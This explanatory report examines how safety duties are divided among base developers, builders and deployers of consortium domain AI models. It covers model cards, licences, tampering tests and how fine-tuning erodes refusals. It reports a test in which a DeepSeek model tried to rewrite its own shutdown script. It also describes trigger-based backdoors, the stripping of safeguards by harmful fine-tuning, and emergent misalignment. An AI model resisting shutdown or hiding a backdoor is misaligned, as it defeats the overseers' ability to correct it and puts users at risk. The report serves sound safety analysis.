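# Who is responsible for the safety of domain AI models that industry consortia build on open base models

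## Consortium domain models and the parties who build them

A domain model is a general AI model, called the base model, that has been trained further on material from one field, such as power engineering, medicine, finance or law. The base model is usually open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them under a licence. Single companies build some domain models, and consortia of companies, research institutes and AI firms build others by pooling data, money or staff.

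The attraction of building on an open base model is the low cost. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a model for legal, tax and news work that the publisher Thomson Reuters built on an open-weight base in 2026. They put the computing cost of the final training run at under $450,000. The whole effort, including staff, experts and reusable infrastructure, cost about $40 million, which is very little for a frontier laboratory but a lot for a hospital.

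Responsibility for safety is harder to divide than cost. The laboratory that released the base model may never hear of the utility that uses a model derived from it, and the firm that trained the derived model may have no contract with the people who read its answers.

### From base model to finished product

The base developer, the laboratory that trains and releases the base model, first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous corpus. The raw pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably decline dangerous requests or indicate when it lacks an answer.

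A model normally learns those habits in the next stage, through instruction tuning and the preference training that follows. The base developer shows the model example conversations, then rewards the answers the developer prefers, including refusals and honest statements of doubt. Engineers call these steps post-training. Chen and colleagues built their method on the hypothesis that a model's values come mainly from post-training, and that later training can therefore change them fairly easily. If they are right, later training can also easily remove those values, even unintentionally.

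Domain training is everything after that. It can include continued pretraining on the field's own documents, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each attempt. The builder is the firm that carries out this training. If it starts from the raw pretrained version, it has to teach the model refusal and honesty itself. The instruction-tuned version already has the base developer's safety behaviour, but the builder can damage that behaviour without noticing.

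Chen and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. They warn that ordinary continued pretraining on such a model disproportionately harms what it learned in post-training. To keep old skills in use, they mixed general material into the domain text, making up about a third of the 200-billion-token set. They then merged model weights to limit the loss, and followed this with preference training and reinforcement learning. They left out a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it tends to make a model forget.

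To turn the trained weights into a product, someone adds retrieval, which fetches documents from a database and gives them to the model, along with software tools and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. These additions can change the answers a good deal. In blind comparisons on legal questions, experts preferred the full Thomson system 57% of the time and a version with only news tools 24% of the time. Filters are particularly important for safety. Chen and colleagues left the closed commercial models out of their adversarial tests because unknown filters probably sit between the public access point and the model. A builder who downloads open weights does not get the filters that a base developer runs on its own hosted service, and must add their own or go without.

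### Inherited and introduced risk

An inherited risk is a fault or hazard in the base model that survives domain training. An introduced risk is one that domain training or its data creates, including the loss of the base model's safety behaviour. The Thomson project has a measured example of each.

The fault inherited from Qwen3.5-397B was political slant; the model scored 51.5 out of 100 on the team's test of political neutrality. Researchers from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London compared the model's internal activity on sensitive and neutral prompts, found the direction in which the two differed, and edited the weights to suppress it. They then trained the model to favour responses that followed a written constitution, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. The realigned model scored 85.3 and the finished Thomson model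 97.3.

The repair also lowered the model's pass rate on a separate suite of 11,167 test cases covering jailbreaks, privacy, harmful content and unreliable claims. The base model passed 95.9% of them, and the rate fell to 78.8% after the value realignment. Later training raised it to 93.4%, still below the base model's rate. On reliability of information, the pass rate fell from 94.7% to 65.2% and recovered to 89.8%, while on privacy the final model matched the base at 99.0%.

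A narrower test gave little sign of this. The realigned model's refusal rate for unsafe requests dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, while its score on the broad suite, run in the same non-reasoning mode, fell by almost 15 points. Anyone who had seen only the first figure would have approved the model. The second figure also has limits, since another AI model did the grading, nobody calibrated that grading against human judgement, and the attacks did not adapt to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues say the results are no "general safety certification".

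They also argue that once a builder has trained a few generations from its own checkpoints, the original dependence on someone else's model becomes "of little relevance". This is plausible as a claim about commercial independence but weaker as a claim about safety. They concede that they have no control over the data behind the base model, and they cite early research suggesting that some properties from pretraining resist later change. A fault that nobody has looked for can pass down through any number of generations, regardless of who trained them.

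### Who can see what, and who can change it

Seven parties can be involved between the pretraining run and a decision in a control room or clinic. One organisation often fills several of these roles, and contracts shift the boundaries between them, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own training data and tests; little of what happens after download | The next release, but not copies already in use |
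| Coordinator, which leads a consortium and usually releases its model | Members' requirements, and as much of the builder's work as the contract opens to it | Scope, release date, conditions of membership |
| Data contributor | Its own documents and their known errors | What it hands over, and on what terms |
| Builder | Base weights, domain data, training runs; rarely the base model's training data | The domain model's weights |
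| Cloud host | Computing load and, under some contracts, inputs and outputs | Access, hosting security, any filters it runs |
| Deployer, such as a utility, hospital, bank or law firm | Real use, local records, complaints | Retrieval sources, filters, permissions, whether to use the model at all |
| Professional who uses the output | One answer and the case at hand | Whether to act on the answer |

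No party in the table sees both how the model was built and how it performs in use. The base developer knows most about what went into the model, and the professional is the first to learn that an answer was wrong. The information passed between them is mainly in the model card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests, intended uses and limits.

A model card can contain little information about the model. In April 2026 the British company Cosine built a coding model, Lumen Outpost, by fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. The model's card, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026), describes training against graders for code quality and conversational tone. It refers the reader to Moonshot's card for capabilities and benchmarks, and it reports no safety tests. Moonshot's card cannot substitute for those tests,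 because Moonshot tested different weights.

These names all describe the work that was done, but the EU AI Act assigns its duties to a legal role, the "provider", which need not be the firm that ran the training.

### Four ways of organising the work

In a sector consortium, a body that the industry already trusts acts as coordinator. For example, EPRI, a non-profit energy research institute, leads the Open Power AI Consortium, which NVIDIA announced in March 2025. EPRI supplies the data and develops the models with NVIDIA and the start-up Articul8.

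A laboratory can also do the domain training itself and release the result for others to adapt, as Google did with its medical model MedGemma in May 2025. This arrangement has no coordinator. Each hospital group or start-up that trains the model further becomes a separate builder, and the laboratory may not know how many there are.

Thomson, from August 2026, is one firm's model, built with outside help. DatologyAI curated the text for continued pretraining, Imperial worked on the values, and Thomson Reuters put its name on the model. Smaller firms can outsource more of the work. In *Sovereign AI you control*, Cosine offers to optimise an open-weight model of the client's choosing for the client's tasks and data. The client then owns a model whose training it may not be equipped to check.

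The last arrangement is a project between a government and a company. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) and Arcee AI, an American laboratory, announced one called Genesis-Science-1.

True consortia, in which several organisations build a model and make decisions about it together, are rare. Many "consortium" models are one firm's work under a shared name, and a list of partners in a press release is poor evidence of who did what. Three announcements from the summer of 2026 show how loosely the word can be used.

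### Three projects from 2026

The Canadian AI Consortium is building shared AI infrastructure rather than a domain model. Sun Life (2026), an insurer and founding member, announced the consortium in July with Scotiabank, the telecoms company TELUS and the technology firm Lightworks. Its main product is the Agentic Control Plane, software that lets a company monitor and restrict the AI models and agents it already runs. The members process more than two trillion tokens a month through it. Two further projects cover shared monitoring and access to computing. In Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence consortium formed to advance infrastructure development*, a Sun Life executive explains that members own the intellectual property and may use it permanently without paying licence fees. The members do joint engineering, and their product could help a deployer catch a misbehaving model. But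 they have no common base model, so there is no shared set of weights for anyone to be responsible for.

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) names BAE Systems, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BT among the members of a coalition that would "co-design" Lumen Sovereign, a planned AI model. The members signed memoranda of understanding, and Cosine does the training. In *Building sovereign AI capability through trusted partnerships* (2026), the London Stock Exchange Group describes its role as working with Cosine to define use cases, security requirements and governance standards. The planned uses range from software engineering and cybersecurity to money-laundering alerts and clinical trials, so Lumen Sovereign is more a model for regulated industries in general than for any one field.

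It is unclear whose base model Cosine is building on. Cosine says it will "upcycle" a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture, a design that sends each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Upcycling usually means enlarging a model that someone has already trained. Cosine also plans "instruction recovery", which suggests that the starting model could already follow instructions. Yet Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine is not adapting an existing open-source checkpoint. Both accounts can be true if Cosine is enlarging its own weights or borrowing only the design. The most obvious candidate, Kimi-K2.6, fits badly because it has 384 routed experts and a trillion parameters, whereas the model planned in Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* has 192 to 256 experts and reaches a trillion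 parameters only after enlargement. Until Cosine names the starting point, a prospective deployer cannot tell which inherited risks to look for. In December 2026 the company still called the model "planned", with a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027.

The origins of Genesis-Science-1 are clearer. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), it is built on the next generation of Arcee's own Trinity models, so no separate base developer could be blamed for an inherited fault. It is a domain model in a broad sense, since its domain is scientific computing, from materials to energy systems. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes each party's role. Arcee secures the computing, curates data, and trains, evaluates and releases the model. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material, design evaluations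 and validate results. Outside contributors may offer data or tests and state how Arcee and the DOE may use them.

More builders may join, since the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has invited other teams to fine-tune versions for particular fields and other companies to contribute base models with "transparent provenance". The similarly named Genesis Mission Consortium is a separate partnership hub. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 companies had pledged tools and computing credits to it by October.

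### Safety properties and the four duties

A safety property is a behaviour of the finished product that someone can test and whose failure can hurt people. Examples include refusing to help with an attack on a substation, getting a drug dose right, keeping one client's files out of another client's answer, and admitting uncertainty when the evidence is thin. The Thomson figures show that one property can hold steady while another collapses, so a statement that a model "is safe" or that a partner "owns safety" is of little use unless it names the properties it covers.

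Being responsible for a safety property involves four separate duties: testing for it on the version that people will use, documenting the results and passing them on, repairing any faults, and paying if a fault harms a person or a business.

Suppose a power-industry model gives a technician the wrong procedure for isolating a line. Only people who know the correct procedure can write a test for this error, so that task probably falls to the coordinator's members. The organisation that releases the model writes the model card and should record the error there. A lasting repair is up to the builder because retraining requires the weights, the data and the computing power, although the utility could block the topic with a filter the same afternoon. This division of tasks does not determine who compensates an injured technician.

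Faults are especially awkward to fix with open weights. If the base developer finds a fault and publishes a corrected base model, nobody can recall the old copies, and every domain model made from the old version stays as it was. Each builder has to repeat its domain training on the new version and test again, and each deployer has to install the result.

The announcements from the summer of 2026 cover the first duty much more fully than the last two. For Genesis-Science-1, the laboratories design tests, Arcee runs evaluations, and the laboratories judge the results. After release, the U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves evaluations, audit logs and deployment controls to "the institution responsible for the work", which in practice means the deployer. Neither Arcee nor the department says who will correct a fault that a laboratory finds a year later, or who will bear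 the loss if someone has relied on the faulty model. The Lumen Sovereign coalition has settled less. Its members help write the governance standards, which a bank can do without taking on any of the four duties.

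## What the base developer has tested and what its licence says

Before training, a consortium can learn much about its base model from public documents, mainly the model card, the technical report and the licence. It should check that they apply to the exact files it plans to download, because versions with the same name can differ in their testing and licence terms.

### Which version the consortium has

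One model name can cover several versions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 models, lists a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model, Scout, and instruction-tuned versions of the larger one, Maverick, at two levels of numerical precision. It recommends that anyone reporting results name the specific version and, ideally, the revision of the files.

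*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, among the changes that can impair a model's safety. A builder that trains one version and ships a quantized copy should therefore test the copy it ships.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says only that the choice between the raw and instruction-tuned versions depends on the application. The raw version has few built-in refusals, while the instruction-tuned version may refuse requests the builder wants it to answer. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Meta's technical report on Llama 2, an earlier model, which listed unqualified medical, financial and legal advice among the risks that preference training was meant to reduce. A hospital consortium wants a model that answers medical questions,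 so it deliberately trains the model against such caution. This training may also weaken refusals the hospitals want to keep, and only testing the model before and after training can show whether it has.

Old versions can also become hard to obtain. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and points users to Llama 3.3 70B instead. A consortium that recorded only "Llama 70B" could not later tell which test results applied to its model. Consortia should keep their own copies of the weights, the model card and the licence.

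### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. They recorded how much each developer had written about five kinds of safeguard that are especially important for open-weight models. The reporting was uneven, as the results for four of the families show.

| Base model | Selecting training data for safety | Tests after tampering with the model |
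|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards, which are training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and making its copies and descendants traceable. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it, and they did not judge the quality of what developers described. The count also leaves out the separate filter models that Alibaba and NVIDIA publish. The model families are now more than a year old, so a consortium has to do the same check on the model it is considering.

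Outside ratings cover newer models but mostly assess companies rather than individual models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. OpenAI received a C overall, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. For risk assessment, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F, which the scale defines as "No credible assessment". Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of such testing by the other three. Those three did not answer its survey, so some of the low marks may reflect missing information.

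A company's good safety score can also come from a model that the public can't download. Alibaba had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, of the eight companies with results on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that covers harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination. The model tested was Qwen3.6-max-preview, from a line whose weights Alibaba keeps private. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.80 and Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.67, and both come from lines with downloadable models. Rankings also change with the test. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came sixth of the eight on HELM Safety but first on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies.

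The institute also reproduces a result from the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, that is relevant to professional use. The center's public dashboard compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy on 2,500 expert-written academic questions. The calibration error, where lower is better, was 28.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 57.1 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 80.5 for Mistral's Large 3. A model built on a badly calibrated base may inherit its overconfidence, and a benchmark of refusals would not detect this.

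### Tests with the filters off

When a developer tests its own hosted service, it tests the model together with the company's filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the safety organisation Concordia AI gave a DeepSeek model the opportunity to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model attempted this 40% of the time without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. One scenario is weak evidence about DeepSeek's models in general, but it shows how much a hosted result can differ from the result for the downloaded weights. A utility that builds on those weights starts from the higher rate.

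About a week after that evaluation, DeepSeek published a policy that addresses this problem. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company will test every candidate for open release without service-level safeguards. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with existing models:

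- If it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- If it matches or exceeds that model but falls short of the frontier, DeepSeek requires further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- If it reaches the frontier, DeepSeek must first document a sufficient safety margin below its own red lines.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires an ethics committee of at least seven members to approve releases in the upper two tiers, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

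For a consortium, these tests are more useful than tests of a hosted service because they are run on the model roughly as a builder receives it. The tiers are less useful because they are relative, so the threshold for the easiest tier rises whenever any laboratory releases a stronger open model. They also concern whether a release would add to catastrophic risk, not whether the model is fit for a control room. The evidence for a top-tier release goes into an internal record, which the consortium may never see.

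### Tests after deliberately harmful training

Anyone with a model's weights can train it to be harmful, so testing only the original model underestimates the risk of releasing it. A tampering test measures what a model can do after someone has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm or altered it in some other way.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate the risk if others did the same, and it published the test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with a published test of this kind. They also report that OpenAI tried filtering harmful material out of the training data and found its version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss.

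Other researchers have had more success with filtering, which can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Safety measures added after pretraining have typically failed within dozens of steps of such fine-tuning, and the best held for only several hundred when outside teams attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

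Domain training can undo the benefit of filtering. A developer can make a base model safer by leaving dangerous biology out of its training data, but a medical consortium may then add some of it back because its doctors need it. Retrieval can have a similar effect without any training. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

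A tampering test on the base model also does not cover the domain model. If a coordinator releases the weights of a model that contains far more information about pathogens or power grids than the base did, an attacker will start from that model. The coordinator is then the base developer for anyone who builds on it, and should repeat the tampering test on the domain model.

### Hazards outside the developers' lists

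Developers focus mainly on catastrophic and criminal hazards. Meta's model card for Llama 4, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a catalogue of companies' terms and policies, lists these critical risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek's four risk areas are similar in scale.

Neither list includes a wrong drug dose, an unsafe procedure for isolating a power line, an invented legal precedent or a bank's credit decision based on a misread account. The list of cyberattacks may not fully cover the power industry, because a general test of hacking ability can leave out the equipment and protocols of a substation.

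The usual safety tests are also poorly suited to domain models, because most of them check whether a model declines a bad request. In a hospital or control room, the more common danger is that a professional asks a legitimate question and gets a confident wrong answer. A model that refuses every harmful request in a safety benchmark could still give a clinician the wrong dose. The consortium has to plan and pay for tests of such errors from the start.

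### Faults that a builder can hardly find

Some inherited faults escape even a careful builder because finding them takes knowledge of how the base developer trained the model.

The most alarming problem is a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, someone could train a model to write sound code except when a certain company's name appears in the request. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the name. Casper and colleagues point out that models with complex supply chains are more exposed, since any party that modifies a model can insert a backdoor. A consortium's domain model has such a supply chain, and a data contributor or contractor could introduce a backdoor as easily as the base developer could.

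Slanted training data is less sinister and probably more common. If a base model has read mostly American clinical guidelines, it may recommend drugs or doses that differ from local practice. The builder can measure a slant it already suspects, as Thomson Reuters did with political neutrality, but it cannot easily identify others because it has not seen the training data.

A high benchmark score may reflect memory instead of skill if the training data included the test questions and their answers. This risk is serious for medical and legal exams because their questions circulate widely online, and these are the tests that a hospital or law firm would find most reassuring. A consortium can protect itself by writing new questions, keeping them off the internet, and withholding them from the builder until the final test.

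Access to the training data would help with all of these faults, but few developers give it. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, lists no research paper for Llama 4 and only the code for running the model, not for training it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, contrasts such releases with the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, which come with their data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, with much of their data available. A builder can search published data for its own test questions or for gaps in coverage, but could still miss a well-disguised backdoor.

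Cryptography may eventually give builders another way to check a base developer's account of its training. With a "proof of training", a developer could show that it followed a certain process or left out certain data without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights takes less computation but so far works badly for models made by merging several others. For now, builders mostly have to trust the developer's account.

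### What the licence leaves to the user

Most open-weight models have permissive licences. According to Lambert, DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Both licences let builders modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices, and both provide it "as is", without warranty. Terms can change between releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026. Two months later, it added a security review to the GLM-5.3 licence for companies above a $10 billion threshold, which could affect large banks and utilities.

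Meta's terms for Llama 4 are stricter and are the clearest example of how a developer can pass safety duties to downstream users. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is appropriate, and the user takes on the risks of using it. Meta excludes liability for lost profits and for indirect or consequential damages. The user must also indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party brings a claim that arises from using or distributing the model. If an injured technician sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its costs from the builder or the utility. A court might not uphold these terms, and Lambert notes that many of the custom conditions in model licences remain untested in court.

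The licence incorporates a list of prohibited uses, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), and several of them affect consortia directly.

Meta's policy prohibits using Llama 4 to operate critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing the city of Burlington's grid, which is prohibited. Government certification as an infrastructure operator does not change this. The company may still use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid, such as drafting letters to customers. An assistant that tells technicians how to isolate a line falls between these two cases, though closer to the prohibited one. Nuclear operators face a broader restriction, because the policy names "nuclear industries or applications" without limiting the ban to operations.

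Meta forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine, law, finance and other professions. This wording does not stop a licensed doctor from using a Llama-based tool, but a service that gives patients a diagnosis without a doctor is much harder to defend. The clause on operating infrastructure may also affect hospitals, because Meta defines infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy. The United States counts health care as a critical infrastructure sector, but Meta's examples do not settle whether running a ward would count as operating infrastructure.

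**European companies.** Meta grants companies whose principal place of business is in the EU no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal. A French utility therefore cannot train its own version of either, but it may be the end user of a product that an American company has built on one. The American company may use developers in its own EU office, but an affiliate based in the EU may not take part in development or distribution. European members of a transatlantic consortium could contribute requirements and use the finished product, but they could not build it. The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not override Meta's licence.

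The policy also prohibits users from intentionally removing safety measures, so a builder that wants to train away refusals, even for a good medical reason, should first ask Meta, which considers requests for otherwise prohibited uses case by case. Users must also tell end users about any "known dangers" of their system. The builder or the deployer must therefore document dangers, but only those that someone has found, so a builder that runs few tests will have few to report.

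Such licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. But a regulated utility has more to lose than an anonymous user. If the utility breaches the licence, Meta can terminate it, and the utility would then have to delete a model that its daily work may depend on.

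Meta no longer applies these terms to everything it releases. Baseten, which hosts models, lists Meta's newer Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. A permissive licence like this would remove the contractual obstacle for a utility, but it would not show that the model is safe to use on a grid.

### Who should do the testing

Base developers argue, with good reason, that only the deployer knows how it will use a model. Meta cannot see inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded Llama, and no laboratory could write tests for every hospital's drug list or every utility's switching rules. Meta offers tools for the deployer's share of the work. The Llama 4 model card, as reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, says developers should deploy Meta's separate filters with the model.

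The argument applies to only part of what the licence covers, though. Knowing its own wards does not help a deployer discover a backdoor or establish whether exam questions were in the training data. Critics also doubt that developers do the safety work that only they can do. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They argue that outsiders cannot verify whether a company has applied such a framework or whether it works.

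A builder that holds the weights can run almost any test of behaviour. Thomson Reuters, for example, ran more than 11,000 test cases on a model it had not pretrained. But builders lack the training data, and many consortia also lack the money and specialist staff. Cost is a reason for the base developer to run the general tests even where others could, because every builder could use one thorough set of results for the unfiltered model. A hundred builders working separately would repeat the same tests, most of them less well.

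It makes sense to divide the testing according to what each test requires. The base developer should check for contamination and backdoors, test the model without filters and after tampering, and publish the results. The consortium should write tests specific to its field and run them on the finished domain model. It should also rerun the general tests, since domain training may have changed the results. Each deployer should then test the product with its own documents and staff.

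An "as is" licence does not oblige the base developer to do its share of the safety work, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. A consortium has the most influence before it commits to a base model, when it can favour one with published data and unfiltered test results and put its questions to the developer. Where one company fills both roles, as Arcee does for Genesis-Science-1, the partners can write these checks into their agreement. A consortium that has only downloaded the weights has no such agreement and should treat every property without a published test as untested.

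## How domain training changes safety, and how to measure it

Domain training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Researchers have since tested medical, legal and financial models and found that some are less safe than their bases, some are safer, and some differ mainly in the kind of mistake they make. A consortium therefore has to measure the effect of its own training rather than rely on published results.

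### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the builder gives the model a question and an example answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In a typical set of medical training questions, every question comes with an answer, so each adjustment rewards answering rather than declining. The adjustments also change the weights that produce refusals, because a model does not store refusals separately from its other abilities.

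In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After training, the share of harmful requests in a standard benchmark that Llama complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Guo and colleagues also traced the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a model. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. The model still carried the information that a request was harmful, but this no longer decided the answer. Copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds,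 because the final layer feeds straight into the choice of the first word, so copying it would transfer most of the difference whatever the cause.

The training in this experiment changed all the weights, and Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop most builders would have noticed. Many builders use a gentler method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training with LoRA on 100 examples did not weaken Llama's refusals. After 5,000 examples, Llama complied with 44.8% of the harmful requests, but its MMLU score had fallen only to 65.3%, so a builder who checked only knowledge scores would have seen little wrong. Qwen, trained the same way, complied with only 9.1% of the requests.

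Cleaning the data does not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its refusals, as measured by the direction in which each example pushed the weights. Llama still complied with more than half of the harmful requests afterward.

How far the new answers differ from the model's own seems to matter more. The evidence comes from a National Research Council Canada study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B twice on the same questions, once with the data set's answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less. This is a problem for consortia, which train models to get answers that the base model would not have written.

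### Tests of medical, legal and financial models

Alpaca is not a domain data set, so these experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of what will happen to a hospital's model. Several studies have tested domain models directly.

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow professional ethics. The researchers used the codes of the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, to develop 2,635 requests that a professional should refuse, such as how to leak a client's secrets to the press without getting caught. They kept a request only if three experts in the field agreed that it broke the code. Nineteen models answered each request three times, and two other models graded the answers from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

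GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both closed general models, were among the safest. Two legal models, DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B-Instruct, and a financial one, FS-LLaMA, were among the worst. The legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's problem and suggested workarounds. But AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and the medical model MedAlpaca did relatively well, so domain training does not always lead to poor safety results. The study cannot isolate the effect of that training because it compares groups of models that differ in size, age and starting point, and several of the domain models have only 7 billion parameters.

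Comparing each domain model with its own base is more informative. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) made 14 such comparisons in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which tested 72 models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. In seven of the 14 pairs, the medical model broke the rules of medical ethics less often than its general counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

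The results differed greatly between model families. The UltraMedical models violated the rules less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models violated them more often. Google's MedGemma 4B violated them more often than its base model, and MedGemma 27B did so less often. A hospital therefore could not use the average to judge the model it planned to buy.

Most patients ask a model ordinary questions, such as how many ibuprofen tablets they can take, rather than asking it to do something unethical. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) put 200 real patient questions to three general models and three medical ones. Three AI judges checked the answers for six kinds of risky language, including doses, instructions to stop or start a treatment, and unhedged confident claims. They also scored, from 0 to 5, the harm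 that could follow if the patient acted on the answer.

The overall scores were almost the same for all six models, between 1.24 and 1.43, but the types of risk differed. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM gave less advice involving high-alert medicines such as insulin and warfarin than the general models they were compared with, but made more overconfident claims. Med42 gave less dosing advice and showed no rise in overconfidence. Doshi suggests that BioMistral and OpenBioLLM picked up a confident tone from the biomedical texts used in their continued pretraining, whereas Med42 learned from clinical instructions.

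Two limitations make these results less certain. The judges agreed poorly on overconfidence and on high-alert medicines, with scores of 0.31 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If we count only the four categories on which they agreed reasonably well, BioMistral is safer than its general counterpart, so the finding of no change in the total depends partly on the categories where the judges agreed least. The model pairs are also imperfectly matched, because Doshi compared OpenBioLLM, which is built on Llama 3, with Phi-3.5, a different and smaller model, and Med42, also built on Llama 3, with Llama 3.1.

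For small models, the average effect on refusals may be modest. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on health, legal and financial data. The study covered 216 combinations of model, data, method and random seed. In the two models that already refused harmful requests, ordinary domain training raised compliance with such requests by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in Gemma 2 2B after health training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests even before domain training, so its refusal rate could not fall.

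Gemma also lost 10 to 13% of its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after health and financial training. Llama 3.2 1B gained slightly after legal and financial training.

An earlier version of the same paper overstated how much legal training raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests. It reported a rise from 13% to 70%, but the corrected rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. The grading program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. The trained model often wrote them with a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as harmful answers.

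### Emergent misalignment: when the training data gives bad advice

The studies described so far used data that was meant to be correct. Training on wrong answers can have a much broader effect. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code.

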